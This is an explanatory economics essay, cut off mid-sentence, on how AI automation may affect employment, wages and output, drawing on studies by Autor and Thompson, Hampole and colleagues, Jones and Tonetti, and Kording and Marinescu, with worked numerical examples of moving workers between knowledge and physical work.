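When a machine takes over a task, employment in the occupation does not always fall. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that, ten years later, the US has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide how urgent a case is and sign off on reports. An ageing population has also increased demand for scans, so the shortage alone doesn't show how AI affected radiologists' jobs.

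Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on employment and pay depends on whether machines take over the harder or the easier part of a job. They assume that each worker must be able to do all of the job's remaining tasks. If machines do the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If machines do the easiest tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

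Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping but still solved problems, which requires training. Stock and inventory clerks stopped doing tasks such as computing prices, which required more training than the counting and stocking that remained.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
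|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson then looked for the same pattern in 303 US occupations. They compared official lists of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018, and scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. In occupations where required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, pay rose by about 2 per cent and employment fell by about 5 per cent, relative to other occupations. Separately from expertise, occupations with 10 per cent more tasks had about 14 per cent more employment, so losing tasks still tends to reduce the number of jobs.

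Changes in expertise alone account for only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in pay and employment between occupations. The model assumes that the price elasticity of demand is above one. If customers wanted little more bookkeeping when its price fell, Bessen's formula could explain the loss of accounting clerks' jobs without any change in expertise, and Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible.

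Suppose AI takes over the statistics in the office with ten analysts and leaves them the client interviews. People without a statistics degree can then apply, perhaps including some whom AI displaced elsewhere, which puts downward pressure on the analysts' pay. If AI takes over the formatting instead, the analysts' expertise keeps its value, but outsiders find it no easier to get these jobs. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that wages can fall in the first case even though productivity rises.

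### Firms that adopted AI before 2023

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied what happened inside firms that adopted AI between 2010 and 2023. They used résumés to identify employees who built AI systems and what those systems did. They then compared those uses with the tasks of the firm's other staff to measure how exposed each occupation in the firm was to the firm's AI.

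Firms that adopt AI might have grown without it. To isolate AI's effect, Hampole and colleagues relied on firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. When a university began to produce more AI graduates, firms that already hired there could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

If an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's jobs fell by about 14.5 per cent over five years. The loss was smaller when the same amount of exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, and a one standard deviation rise in this concentration increased the occupation's share by about 7.5 per cent. A tool that only files expense reports gives people more time for their other work, whereas a customer-service chatbot can do most of what an agent does.

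Firms that adopted AI increased their revenue, profits and total employment. Within firms, highly paid occupations lost about 3.1 per cent of employment relative to the least exposed ones. Across all firms, their share of employment rose slightly because they were common in the firms that grew. Business, financial and engineering occupations, however, lost nearly 2 per cent of their share over five years. AI could do little of the work in food preparation, but that occupation also lost some of its share because restaurants and similar employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly.

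This is evidence that a firm can use fewer people for the work AI does and still hire more people overall. It doesn't show that total employment rose. The results for occupations are shares, and a growing firm may take customers from its rivals, as the office that captured the whole market did. The method also misses firms that bought their AI from someone else.

Hampole and colleagues' data end in 2023 and largely exclude generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They expect the same forces to apply to it, but the relative strength of those forces could change. A system that can draft, calculate, search and program may take over most of an analyst's tasks at once. Average exposure would then be high and concentration low, the combination that reduced employment the most in their data.

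### If AI does the new tasks too

New tasks have created work for people because machines could not yet do them. Web page designers had jobs in the 1990s because no program could design a web page. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, it may take over the task before many people have been hired to do it.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this would remove the reinstatement effect. Displacement would keep lowering the labour share, and no new tasks would raise it again. Autor and colleagues describe the extreme case, explored by the economist Daniel Susskind, in which machines take over ever more tasks and the labour share approaches zero. People could still find work if they accepted wages below the cost of a machine that did the same job. But that cost would keep falling, and might end up below what a person needs to live on.

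*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) presents a less extreme version, in which the labour share settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance automation and at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear.

Total pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If the share fell from 60 to 10 per cent while output grew tenfold, total pay would rise by two-thirds. On Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, if there had been no reinstatement after 1987 and nothing else had changed, total pay per person would still have grown by about 1 per cent a year. But if displacement were five times as fast, at 3.5 per cent a year, output per person would have to grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year to stop total pay per person from falling.

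Economists who expect reinstatement to continue point first to history. Autor and colleagues note that the labour share has both risen and fallen, and that the variety of work has grown. If machines had only taken tasks away, the labour share should have fallen steadily and people should have crowded into fewer kinds of work. This history is strong evidence about looms, tractors and computers, which could do only the tasks engineers had prepared them for, but weaker evidence about AI that can attempt a new task from a description. The index of job titles that Autor and colleagues use ends in 2018, before such AI existed. The US labour share has also fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

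Their second argument is that new work requires knowledge that few people have yet. Between 2011 and 2023, workers whose job titles first appeared between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 5 per cent more than similar workers in old kinds of jobs, while those whose titles dated from the 1970s earned no more. This suggests that new expertise earns a premium while it is scarce and loses it as more people learn it. AI could make the premium disappear sooner if it learned the new expertise quickly, or last longer if the expertise came mainly from experience that nobody had written down.

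Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that the balance between automation and new tasks depends on incentives. When wages fall, replacing workers saves less money, so firms have more reason to look for new ways to employ them. This would slow automation, but only after workers' pay had fallen. Governments could act sooner by reducing tax incentives to automate and by funding research into technologies that create tasks for people. The US taxes wages while subsidising equipment, which encourages firms to automate even when a machine is barely better than a worker.

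*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) surveyed employers in tax work and found that those who expected more automation were also more likely to expect new tasks, including work with AI systems. These are forecasts, and they don't show how many people the new tasks will employ.

Firms may use AI even for a task that people do better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who finds data, analyses it and drafts a report. If AI does all three steps in a row, a person needs to check only the final report. Giving the analysis back to a person would interrupt the process and add another check, so the firm may leave it to AI even if the person would do it better. The study found that AI is more likely to do a given step where it also does the neighbouring ones. If a new task appears in the middle of such a process, AI could therefore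 do it from the start.

The objection is strongest for new knowledge work, which AI can attempt without any new equipment. Physical tasks are harder to take over. A machine that did the work of a "wind turbine erector", also a recent job title, would have to lift and bolt parts together at the top of a tower. If AI took over new knowledge tasks as soon as they appeared but machines could not do the physical ones, the labour share would stop falling once people had only physical work left. The analysts would then have to compete for that work, and their pay would depend on demand for it.

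## What a tenfold gain in knowledge work does to physical output

After a large productivity gain in knowledge work, demand for physical work depends on how readily cheap knowledge can replace physical products. An imaginary economy of 100 equally paid workers can show this. Fifty do knowledge work and fifty do physical work, and each produces one unit a week. AI then makes every knowledge worker ten times as productive, while physical workers' productivity stays the same.

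Economists often add two kinds of output together with a constant-elasticity function. If K is knowledge output, P is physical output and both have equal weight, total output Y is

Y = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½P^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two outputs, rather than between workers and machines as in Carpena and Galle's model. Total output starts at 50. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

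1/Y = ½(1/K + 1/P)

When physical output is scarce, 1/P is large, and it keeps the total low however much knowledge output there is.

### If nobody changes jobs

If all 100 workers stay where they are, knowledge output rises from 50 to 500 and physical output stays at 50. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises by 82 per cent, from 50 to 90.9. The two outputs would be worth 5.5 times as much at the old prices, but buyers have little use for so many extra plans and reports without more buildings, meals and operations.

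Pay changes more than total output does. At this elasticity, buyers take ten times as much knowledge output for each unit of physical output only if the relative price of knowledge output falls to a hundredth of what it was. A knowledge worker who makes ten times as many units therefore earns a tenth as much as a physical worker. Compared with their pay before AI, physical workers can buy 3.3 times as much and knowledge workers 67 per cent less.

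The result is worse if customers need the two outputs in fixed proportion, such as one set of drawings for each house. The 50 physical workers can still build only 50 houses, and five knowledge workers can now produce all the drawings. The other 45 have nothing to do, and total output does not rise.

### What unlimited software would add

Even unlimited knowledge output would have a limited effect while physical output stayed the same. In the simpler formula, 1/Y is the sum of a knowledge term, ½ × 1/K, and a physical term, ½ × 1/P. In a competitive market, the knowledge term's fraction of that sum equals the share of all income that goes to knowledge output, s. As K grows without limit, the knowledge term shrinks to nothing and leaves only the physical term, which is 1 − s of the original sum. Total output therefore cannot rise above

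1/(1 − s)

times its old level. In the example, s starts at a half, so the ceiling is double the original output, and the tenfold gain already brings the economy most of the way there. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a version for any elasticity below one, which raises 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ).

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the example of software, which accounts for about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces). With a share s of 0.02 and an elasticity of 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, making Americans "just 2% richer".

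The 2 per cent figure is sound, but it covers only what software does now. If unlimited software included AI systems that kept accounts and designed buildings, s would have to include the income of accountants and architects. Jones and Tonetti also support the figure with the size of the publishing industry, which excludes the software that banks and manufacturers write for themselves. And the formula assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves out what programmers would produce in other jobs. If all the people and equipment now producing software were equally productive elsewhere, the gain would be about 4 per cent instead of 2.

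Jones also considers a much larger change, with AI replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. GDP rises by only 19 per cent in this calculation, as reported by Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. The formula gives that number at an elasticity of 0.2, but GDP would double if the elasticity were 0.5.

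| Share of income, s | Ceiling at elasticity 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Up 0.5 per cent | Up 2 per cent | Up 6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Up 19 per cent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 85 per cent | Up 61 per cent | 6.7 times | 296 times |

The ceiling is low across this whole range for a small share such as software's, but for a large share it depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Jones compares production to a chain and argues that making 17 of its 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects, because the other three still limit the chain's strength. If each link has an equal share of income, the 17 make up 85 per cent, and the effect is modest only at the lower elasticities, with no ceiling at all once the elasticity reaches one.

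Jones uses the history of computers to argue for a low elasticity, noting that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have used so much more of it as it became cheaper that its share of income would have risen. Jones and Tonetti find that the share did rise in the late 1990s, to about 4.3 per cent of private business income, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent.

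This is good evidence about machines that needed people to direct them. Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) very quickly, but needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. AI can increasingly make that kind of decision too, so it may replace other knowledge workers more easily than earlier computers did. This does not mean that knowledge output as a whole can replace physical output more easily.

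### If workers can move

Knowledge workers who earn a tenth of what physical workers earn have a strong reason to change jobs. Suppose they can all do physical work as well as the people already doing it, and they keep switching until pay is equal again.

A worker can now produce either ten units of knowledge output or one unit of physical output. For both choices to pay the same, a physical unit has to cost ten times as much as a knowledge unit. By the definition of the elasticity of substitution, a tenfold change in the relative price makes buyers multiply the ratio of knowledge to physical output by 10^σ. But each knowledge worker makes ten units, so the ratio of workers is only a tenth of the ratio of outputs:

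knowledge workers ÷ physical workers = 10^σ ÷ 10 = 10^(σ − 1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, this ratio is 0.32, or 24 knowledge workers and 76 physical workers. Twenty-six people have moved to physical work, which raises physical output by 52 per cent although no physical worker has become more productive.

| Elasticity | Knowledge workers | Physical workers | Physical output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
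| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9 | 91 | Up 82 per cent | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 24 | 76 | Up 52 per cent | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | Unchanged | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 91 | 9 | Down 82 per cent | 5.5 times |

With fixed proportions, if people can change jobs, the 45 who would otherwise be idle have work, because every extra house needs builders. Most of them become builders, and total output rises by 82 per cent instead of staying the same.

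If the elasticity is one, buyers keep spending half their income on each kind of output. Knowledge output grows tenfold and its price relative to physical output falls to a tenth, so workers have no reason to move between knowledge and physical work. If the elasticity is above one, people replace physical products with knowledge products, for example by holding a video call instead of flying to a meeting. Physical work then loses workers even though AI cannot do any of it.

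People are also best off in the bottom row, where the elasticity is 2. Buyers give up most physical output because they prefer what they can get instead for the same money, and total output rises 5.5 times. A fall in physical output would make people worse off only if they still needed it and could not get it, for example because the workers had left for other reasons.

Letting workers change jobs also changes who gains. At an elasticity of 0.5, everyone's pay rises to 2.3 times its old level if workers can move. If they can't, knowledge workers lose two-thirds of their pay, while physical workers' pay rises to 3.3 times its old level. An electrician therefore has a financial interest in keeping former analysts out of the trade, for instance through strict licensing.

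The reasoning goes back to the economist William Baumol, whose *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and one where it hardly changes. His best-known examples come from live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour across its five players, and audiences would object to reducing it. When wages rise together in both sectors, a performance gets steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

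Baumol described two possible outcomes. If people keep buying the two outputs in the same ratio as before, a growing share of the labour force has to work in the stagnant sector. If they don't, that sector's output may dwindle, as he thought had happened to stately houses, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes. But in his equations for an elasticity of one, employment in each sector stays the same, so the number of concerts falls only relative to the number of manufactured goods. The number of concerts itself falls only if the elasticity is above one.

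Baumol's progressive sector was manufacturing, much of which is physical work, and his stagnant sector included teaching. AI partly reverses these roles if it makes productivity grow faster in knowledge work than in physical work. His argument still applies because it depends only on which sector's productivity grows faster.

*Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) extended the argument to any number of sectors and added capital. In the model, the ratio of one sector's employment to another's grows at a rate of (σ − 1) times the difference in their productivity growth. Suppose knowledge productivity grows 5 per cent a year faster than physical productivity and the elasticity, σ, is 0.5. The ratio of knowledge to physical workers then falls by about 2.5 per cent a year, and the productivity gap takes about 47 years to reach tenfold.

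The formula gives the same final numbers whether the gain takes 47 years or five. Over 47 years, 26 moves in a workforce of 100 means about one every two years, and many of these could happen through retirement if young people chose physical trades. Over five years, more than five workers in every hundred would have to move each year.

No elasticity in the table measures how people trade off knowledge work as a whole against physical work. Ngai and Pissarides cite research on manufacturing and services which found that the amounts people consumed changed much less than the amounts they spent, as would happen with an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks in production, based largely on estimates for capital and labour. Both sets of evidence concern other pairs of products or inputs, but they make 0.5 a more reasonable guess than 2.

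The function also assumes that as people get richer, their demand for both outputs grows in the same proportion. Baumol thought demand for higher education and retailing grew quickly with income. If the same is true of nursing, restaurant meals and home repairs, more than 26 people would move.

### Why physical output cannot more than double

The economy begins with 50 of its 100 workers in physical work. Even if AI did all the knowledge work and all 100 people did physical work, each would still produce one unit, so physical output would only double. A hundredfold gain in knowledge productivity at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the number of physical workers to 91 and physical output by 82 per cent. A further thousandfold gain could add at most nine more workers.

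Total output has a higher limit. If knowledge output were unlimited and all 100 people did physical work, total output would be four times its original level at an elasticity of 0.5. It would double because of the ceiling formula and double again because physical output doubled.

The limit on physical output depends on how many people do physical work at the start. If 70 of the 100 already did, moving the other 30 could raise physical output by at most 43 per cent. The tenfold gain would raise it by about a quarter at the same elasticity. An economy with many desk workers can therefore gain more physical output from reallocation than one with few, provided the desk workers can do the new jobs.

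### When the movers are slower, crowded or out of work

The 52 per cent figure depends on generous assumptions. We can see how much each one matters by assuming that the same 26 people leave knowledge work in every case and varying what happens to them afterwards.

A former analyst is unlikely to fit pipes as fast as an experienced plumber. If the 26 are half as productive as the people they join, they add only 13 units, and physical output rises by 26 per cent. They would also earn half as much as their new colleagues, so some might stay in knowledge work. If people took this into account, about 23 would move and physical output would rise by 23 per cent, so assuming that 26 move changes the result little.

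New workers also need tools and places to work. A hospital that hires 50 per cent more surgeons without building any operating theatres will not perform 50 per cent more operations. Suppose the number of tools and sites is fixed, so that physical output is proportional to labour to the power 0.6. Increasing the workforce from 50 to 76 then multiplies output by (76/50)^0.6, a rise of 29 per cent. An exponent of 0.6 is realistic for a typical business, because in a competitive market it would equal labour's share of income, which Jones and Tonetti put at 65 per cent on average for US private business since 1950.

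Other people may retire early, live on a partner's income or keep looking for the kind of job they lost instead of taking physical jobs. Physical output rises by 26 per cent if half of the 26 leave employment and the other half take physical jobs and work at full speed, but it does not rise if all 26 leave.

| What happens to the 26 people | Physical output |
|---|---|
| All move and are fully productive | Up 52 per cent |
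| All move and are half as productive | Up 26 per cent |
| All move, but tools and sites are fixed | Up 29 per cent |
| All move, half as productive, with fixed tools and sites | Up 15 per cent |
| Half leave employment, half move and are fully productive | Up 26 per cent |
| Half leave; the rest are half as productive, with fixed tools and sites | Up 8 per cent |
| All leave employment | Unchanged |

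Each of these obstacles is ordinary, but together they reduce the rise in physical output from 52 per cent to 8 per cent. They affect total output much less. Even if all 26 displaced workers stopped working, the remaining 24 knowledge workers and 50 physical workers would produce 66 per cent more than the original 100 at an elasticity of 0.5. National output could therefore grow strongly while a quarter of the workforce was out of work and housebuilding did not increase.

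Physical output can also fall even if nobody substitutes knowledge products for physical ones. People who earn 2.3 times as much may work less, as Americans did when their incomes rose over the past 150 years. If all 76 physical workers cut their hours by a third, they would produce almost exactly what 50 produced before. With only the original 50 workers, cutting hours by a tenth would reduce physical output by a tenth.

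The losses are smaller when people can move their time within a job. Suppose a nurse spends 32 hours a week with patients and eight hours writing notes, and AI cuts the writing time to a tenth. The same amount of care now takes 32.8 hours instead of 40, so the nurse can look after 22 per cent more patients in a full week. No one has to retrain, although the hospital needs enough beds and patients. AI may therefore increase physical output sooner by freeing time in jobs that combine knowledge and physical work than by freeing analysts to retrain as nurses.

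### Better designs, more equipment and robots

All these calculations hold the productivity of physical workers constant. This isolates the effect of reallocation, but much knowledge work exists to make physical work more productive. For example, engineers design machines, and planners decide where to send lorries.

Small improvements of this kind matter a lot once knowledge output is abundant. In the economy where nobody changes jobs, knowledge output is 500 and the elasticity is 0.5, a second tenfold gain in knowledge productivity would raise total output from 90.9 to 99.0. If AI instead helped engineers and planners make physical workers just 10 per cent more productive, total output would rise to 99.1.

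Better scheduling can raise physical output without new equipment. Amazon uses an AI model called DeepFleet to coordinate the robots in more than 300 of its warehouses, and reports that it improves the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The gain applies only to time spent travelling. If robots' journeys took up a third of the time needed to fill an order, making them 10 per cent shorter would save about 3 per cent of the total. The gain from scheduling is also limited by the amount of wasted time it can remove. If people and machines spend a fifth of their time waiting, a perfect schedule can raise output by at most a quarter.

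Better designs have no such fixed limit, but they usually raise output only when new equipment comes into use. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. AI might design a tractor that does 10 per cent more work in an hour. If farmers replace a twentieth of their tractors each year, the new design would raise the whole fleet's hourly output by only half a per cent in its first year. Engineers also have to test a design in real fields, which takes at least a season however quickly AI produced it.

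A richer economy can also invest in more equipment of the kinds it already has. One combine harvester does the work of dozens of people threshing by hand. In the version of the example with fixed tools and sites, doubling the equipment while keeping 50 physical workers would raise physical output by about 32 per cent (2^0.4), slightly more than moving 26 people into physical work did. Doing both would raise output by 70 per cent.

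Harvesters and operating theatres are physical products too, and workers have to make the steel and pour the concrete for them. An investment boom therefore competes at first with households for the same scarce workers. Until people save more, it also competes with AI for savings, because money spent on data centres cannot pay for harvesters. Land is harder still to expand, and Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. A second harvester on the same field brings the wheat in sooner but does not increase the crop.

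More equipment may also reduce the number of physical jobs while it raises physical output. *Capital Deepening and Non-Balanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2006) presents a model in which an economy that accumulates capital produces relatively more in its most capital-intensive sector, while workers and capital move out of that sector. American farming followed this pattern. An analyst looking for work in a heavily mechanised trade might therefore find that extra investment had made the trade more productive without creating more jobs.

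Unlike other equipment, robots can do a physical worker's tasks instead of only helping with them. Industrial robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting in car plants long before language models existed. AI could speed up this replacement by writing robots' control software and helping engineers design new robots. Jones includes this sequence in his scenario for rapid growth.

Suppose the economy acquires 50 robots at no cost, each producing as much as one physical worker. Physical output doubles to 100 without anyone changing jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises to 3.3 times its original level, compared with 1.8 times without the robots. Knowledge workers, who lost 67 per cent of their pay when physical output stayed at 50, now earn 11 per cent more than before AI, because their work complements the extra physical output. Physical workers earn 2.8 times their pre-AI pay,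 compared with 3.3 times without the robots. The robots' owners receive 42 per cent of all income.

Only this route could take physical output past any limit set by the number of workers, since factories can build more robots but an economy cannot quickly raise more people. How soon that could happen is disputed. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, replying on a personal blog in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier and so puts growth at 30 per cent or more by then.

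Robots' current abilities limit how much they can add to physical output, and so does their need for human staff. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* quotes an Amazon executive as saying that advanced robotics at the company's new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, requires 30 per cent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Analysts could train for some of this work that is physical, but the need for extra staff also means that each robot adds less than it seems to. If every ten robots needed two technicians who would otherwise have done other physical work, the 50 robots in the example would add 40 units instead of 50. Getting from a working prototype to widespread use can also take decades. Jones gives the example of the self-driving car, which engineers have worked on for more than twenty years since the US defence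 research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

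## Whether physical work will remain the bottleneck

Former analysts can move to physical work only while employers still need people to do it. Economists call an input a bottleneck if production needs it, other inputs cannot easily replace it and its supply grows slowly. Physical work is a bottleneck in this sense as long as AI speeds up only knowledge work. It would stop being one if robots became cheap and capable enough to do it, or if firms redesigned production to need much less of it.

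Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compare the problem to batting in baseball. A more intelligent batter would predict the ball's path better but would still miss some balls because they were too fast or out of reach. Extra intelligence helps less and less when the body or machine it directs stays the same, an effect they call "intelligence saturation".

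### A model in which wages rise and then fall

Kording and Marinescu built this idea into their 2025 model of wages. Its knowledge sector combines workers with AI, and its physical sector combines workers with equipment. AI takes over a growing share of knowledge tasks but no physical ones. Workers can do either kind of work and move freely between the two sectors, so everyone earns the same wage.

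The baseline simulation holds the number of workers, the equipment and the amount of AI fixed. It sets the elasticity of substitution between knowledge and physical output at 0.6, so the two are complements. Under these assumptions, the wage is proportional to

(total output ÷ number of physical workers)^(1/0.6)

Higher output raises the wage because it makes physical work scarcer relative to everything else. More physical workers lower the wage because they share the same equipment. The table shows the results of Kording and Marinescu's equations at their baseline values.

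| Knowledge tasks AI does | Workers in physical jobs | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 3.9 times | Up 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 71 per cent | 4.6 times | Up 31 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 87 per cent | 5.4 times | Up 22 per cent |
| All | 100 per cent | 5.8 times | Up 7 per cent |

As AI takes over the first 30 per cent of knowledge tasks, output grows faster than the number of physical workers, and wages rise by a third. After that, automation adds less output but still pushes people into physical jobs. Between 30 per cent and full automation, output rises by another 47 per cent and the number of physical workers by 68 per cent, so wages lose most of their earlier gain.

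Automation can therefore reduce wages in this model only if the share of workers in knowledge jobs falls. This is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, since wages rise at first even though people are leaving knowledge jobs. (Körding and Marinescu's article accidentally reverses the condition and has the share rising.)

Kording and Marinescu apply this test to Hampole and colleagues' finding that food preparation lost some of its share of employment because restaurants seldom adopted AI. If physical jobs as a whole did not gain share, automation should have been raising wages at that time. But the data end in 2023, and the test covers only the average wage. The model also leaves out the cost of changing jobs, so it cannot show what happens to an analyst who has to start again as a junior electrician.

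The fall in wages also depends on the amount of AI staying fixed. In another simulation, AI takes over all knowledge tasks within five years while the amount of AI doubles every six months. Wages then rise throughout and eventually level off. If the amount of AI doubles only every 24 months, wages still rise throughout, but more slowly. If the elasticity is raised to 1.33 as well, wages fall for a while because people replace physical products with knowledge products more easily, but wages later recover and can grow without limit.

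A growing supply of AI is more realistic than a fixed one, since Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. With the baseline values and no new equipment, unlimited AI would eventually raise output to about 18 times its level before automation and wages to about seven times theirs, where both would level off. These limits are high because knowledge work starts with about three-quarters of all income in the baseline, whereas software has only 2 per cent in Jones's example.

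### Which numbers are estimates

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between knowledge and physical output | 0.6 | Estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing |
| Elasticity between different knowledge tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for similar physical goods |
| Growth in knowledge output when its inputs double | 1.92 times | Estimates for professional services |
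| Weight of physical output in total output | 0.2 | Chosen to illustrate a rise and fall in wages |
| Weight of equipment in physical output | 0.7 | Chosen to illustrate a rise and fall in wages |
| Amount of AI | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between knowledge and physical output. Kording and Marinescu use the manufacturing figure because they think capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose, since much factory labour is physical.

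The weights matter just as much. If the weight of physical output is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages keep rising until full automation. Kording and Marinescu chose the weights to make wages rise and then fall, so the simulation shows that this could happen, but not that it probably will.

Equipment has a clearer effect. Doubling it would raise the wage at full automation by 34 per cent, because the workers crowded into physical jobs would have more to work with. Kording and Marinescu therefore suggest investing in physical capital and slowing automation until that investment has caught up. Slower automation would also delay the gains in output.

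They support the idea of saturation with the history of computing. Information and communication technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computers doubled in speed about every two years. They also cite research finding that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time. This is weaker evidence, because the small saving could mean either that extra intelligence was of little use or that those chatbots supplied very little of it.

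### What machines contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti start from tasks instead of sectors. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, but the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. For example, a farm that ploughs ten times as fast still needs someone to bring in the harvest.

A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a person. If machines improve gradually, the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because the machine keeps improving while the person hardly does. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, every machine in this model starts out as a so-so technology.

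Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that extra hours and equipment do not account for. In US private business, it grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. They split this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Baseline growth covers people's own improvement and all other sources of growth, such as better products.

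The calculation of the baseline begins with a measure of labour's productivity that grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let people concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would have raised labour's productivity by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. That leaves about −0.1 per cent for the baseline, so machines must account for all of the growth. Since machines received 35 per cent of income, their lead must have been about 3.6 percentage points a year. The lead was at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries Jones and Tonetti studied, and 9.5 in computers.

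They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, but existing machines had kept improving at the same rate. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that the machines' share of income fell almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 per cent. Further improvements would then have added very little. By this calculation, the US would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023.

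By the same reasoning, if AI only gets better at tasks it already does, growth should slow as those tasks become cheap. Continued growth would require machines to take over more of the work people still do.

### A chatbot's account of history

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and then estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

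Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and in an earlier version of the paper they described it as the key "weak link" in their results. The method appears rushed. In their published instructions for the car industry, for instance, they tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, but repetition would only test whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

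| Assumption | Machines' lead, points a year | Growth lost by stopping in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 2.2 | 57 per cent |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 3.6 | 87 per cent |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 | 134 per cent |
| Elasticity of 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | Not reported |

All these figures are lower bounds. A loss above 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used an elasticity of 0.5 as their main case in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, but had switched to 0.3 by March.

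The last row is the most worrying. If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the evidence that machines improved much faster than people nearly disappears for private business as a whole. The 87 per cent figure is therefore best treated as an illustration. The more general point, that better machines bring diminishing returns unless they take on new tasks, holds as long as the elasticity is below one.

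### Slow growth or an explosion around 2060

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to simulate the future. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research and produces more ideas.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with a machine lead of 3.6 points a year. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or people always have to do 3 per cent of them.

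In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040 (13 per cent in a revised version that Jones presented in May 2026). Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly shows when the equations stop being useful. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year.

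Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number that is roughly

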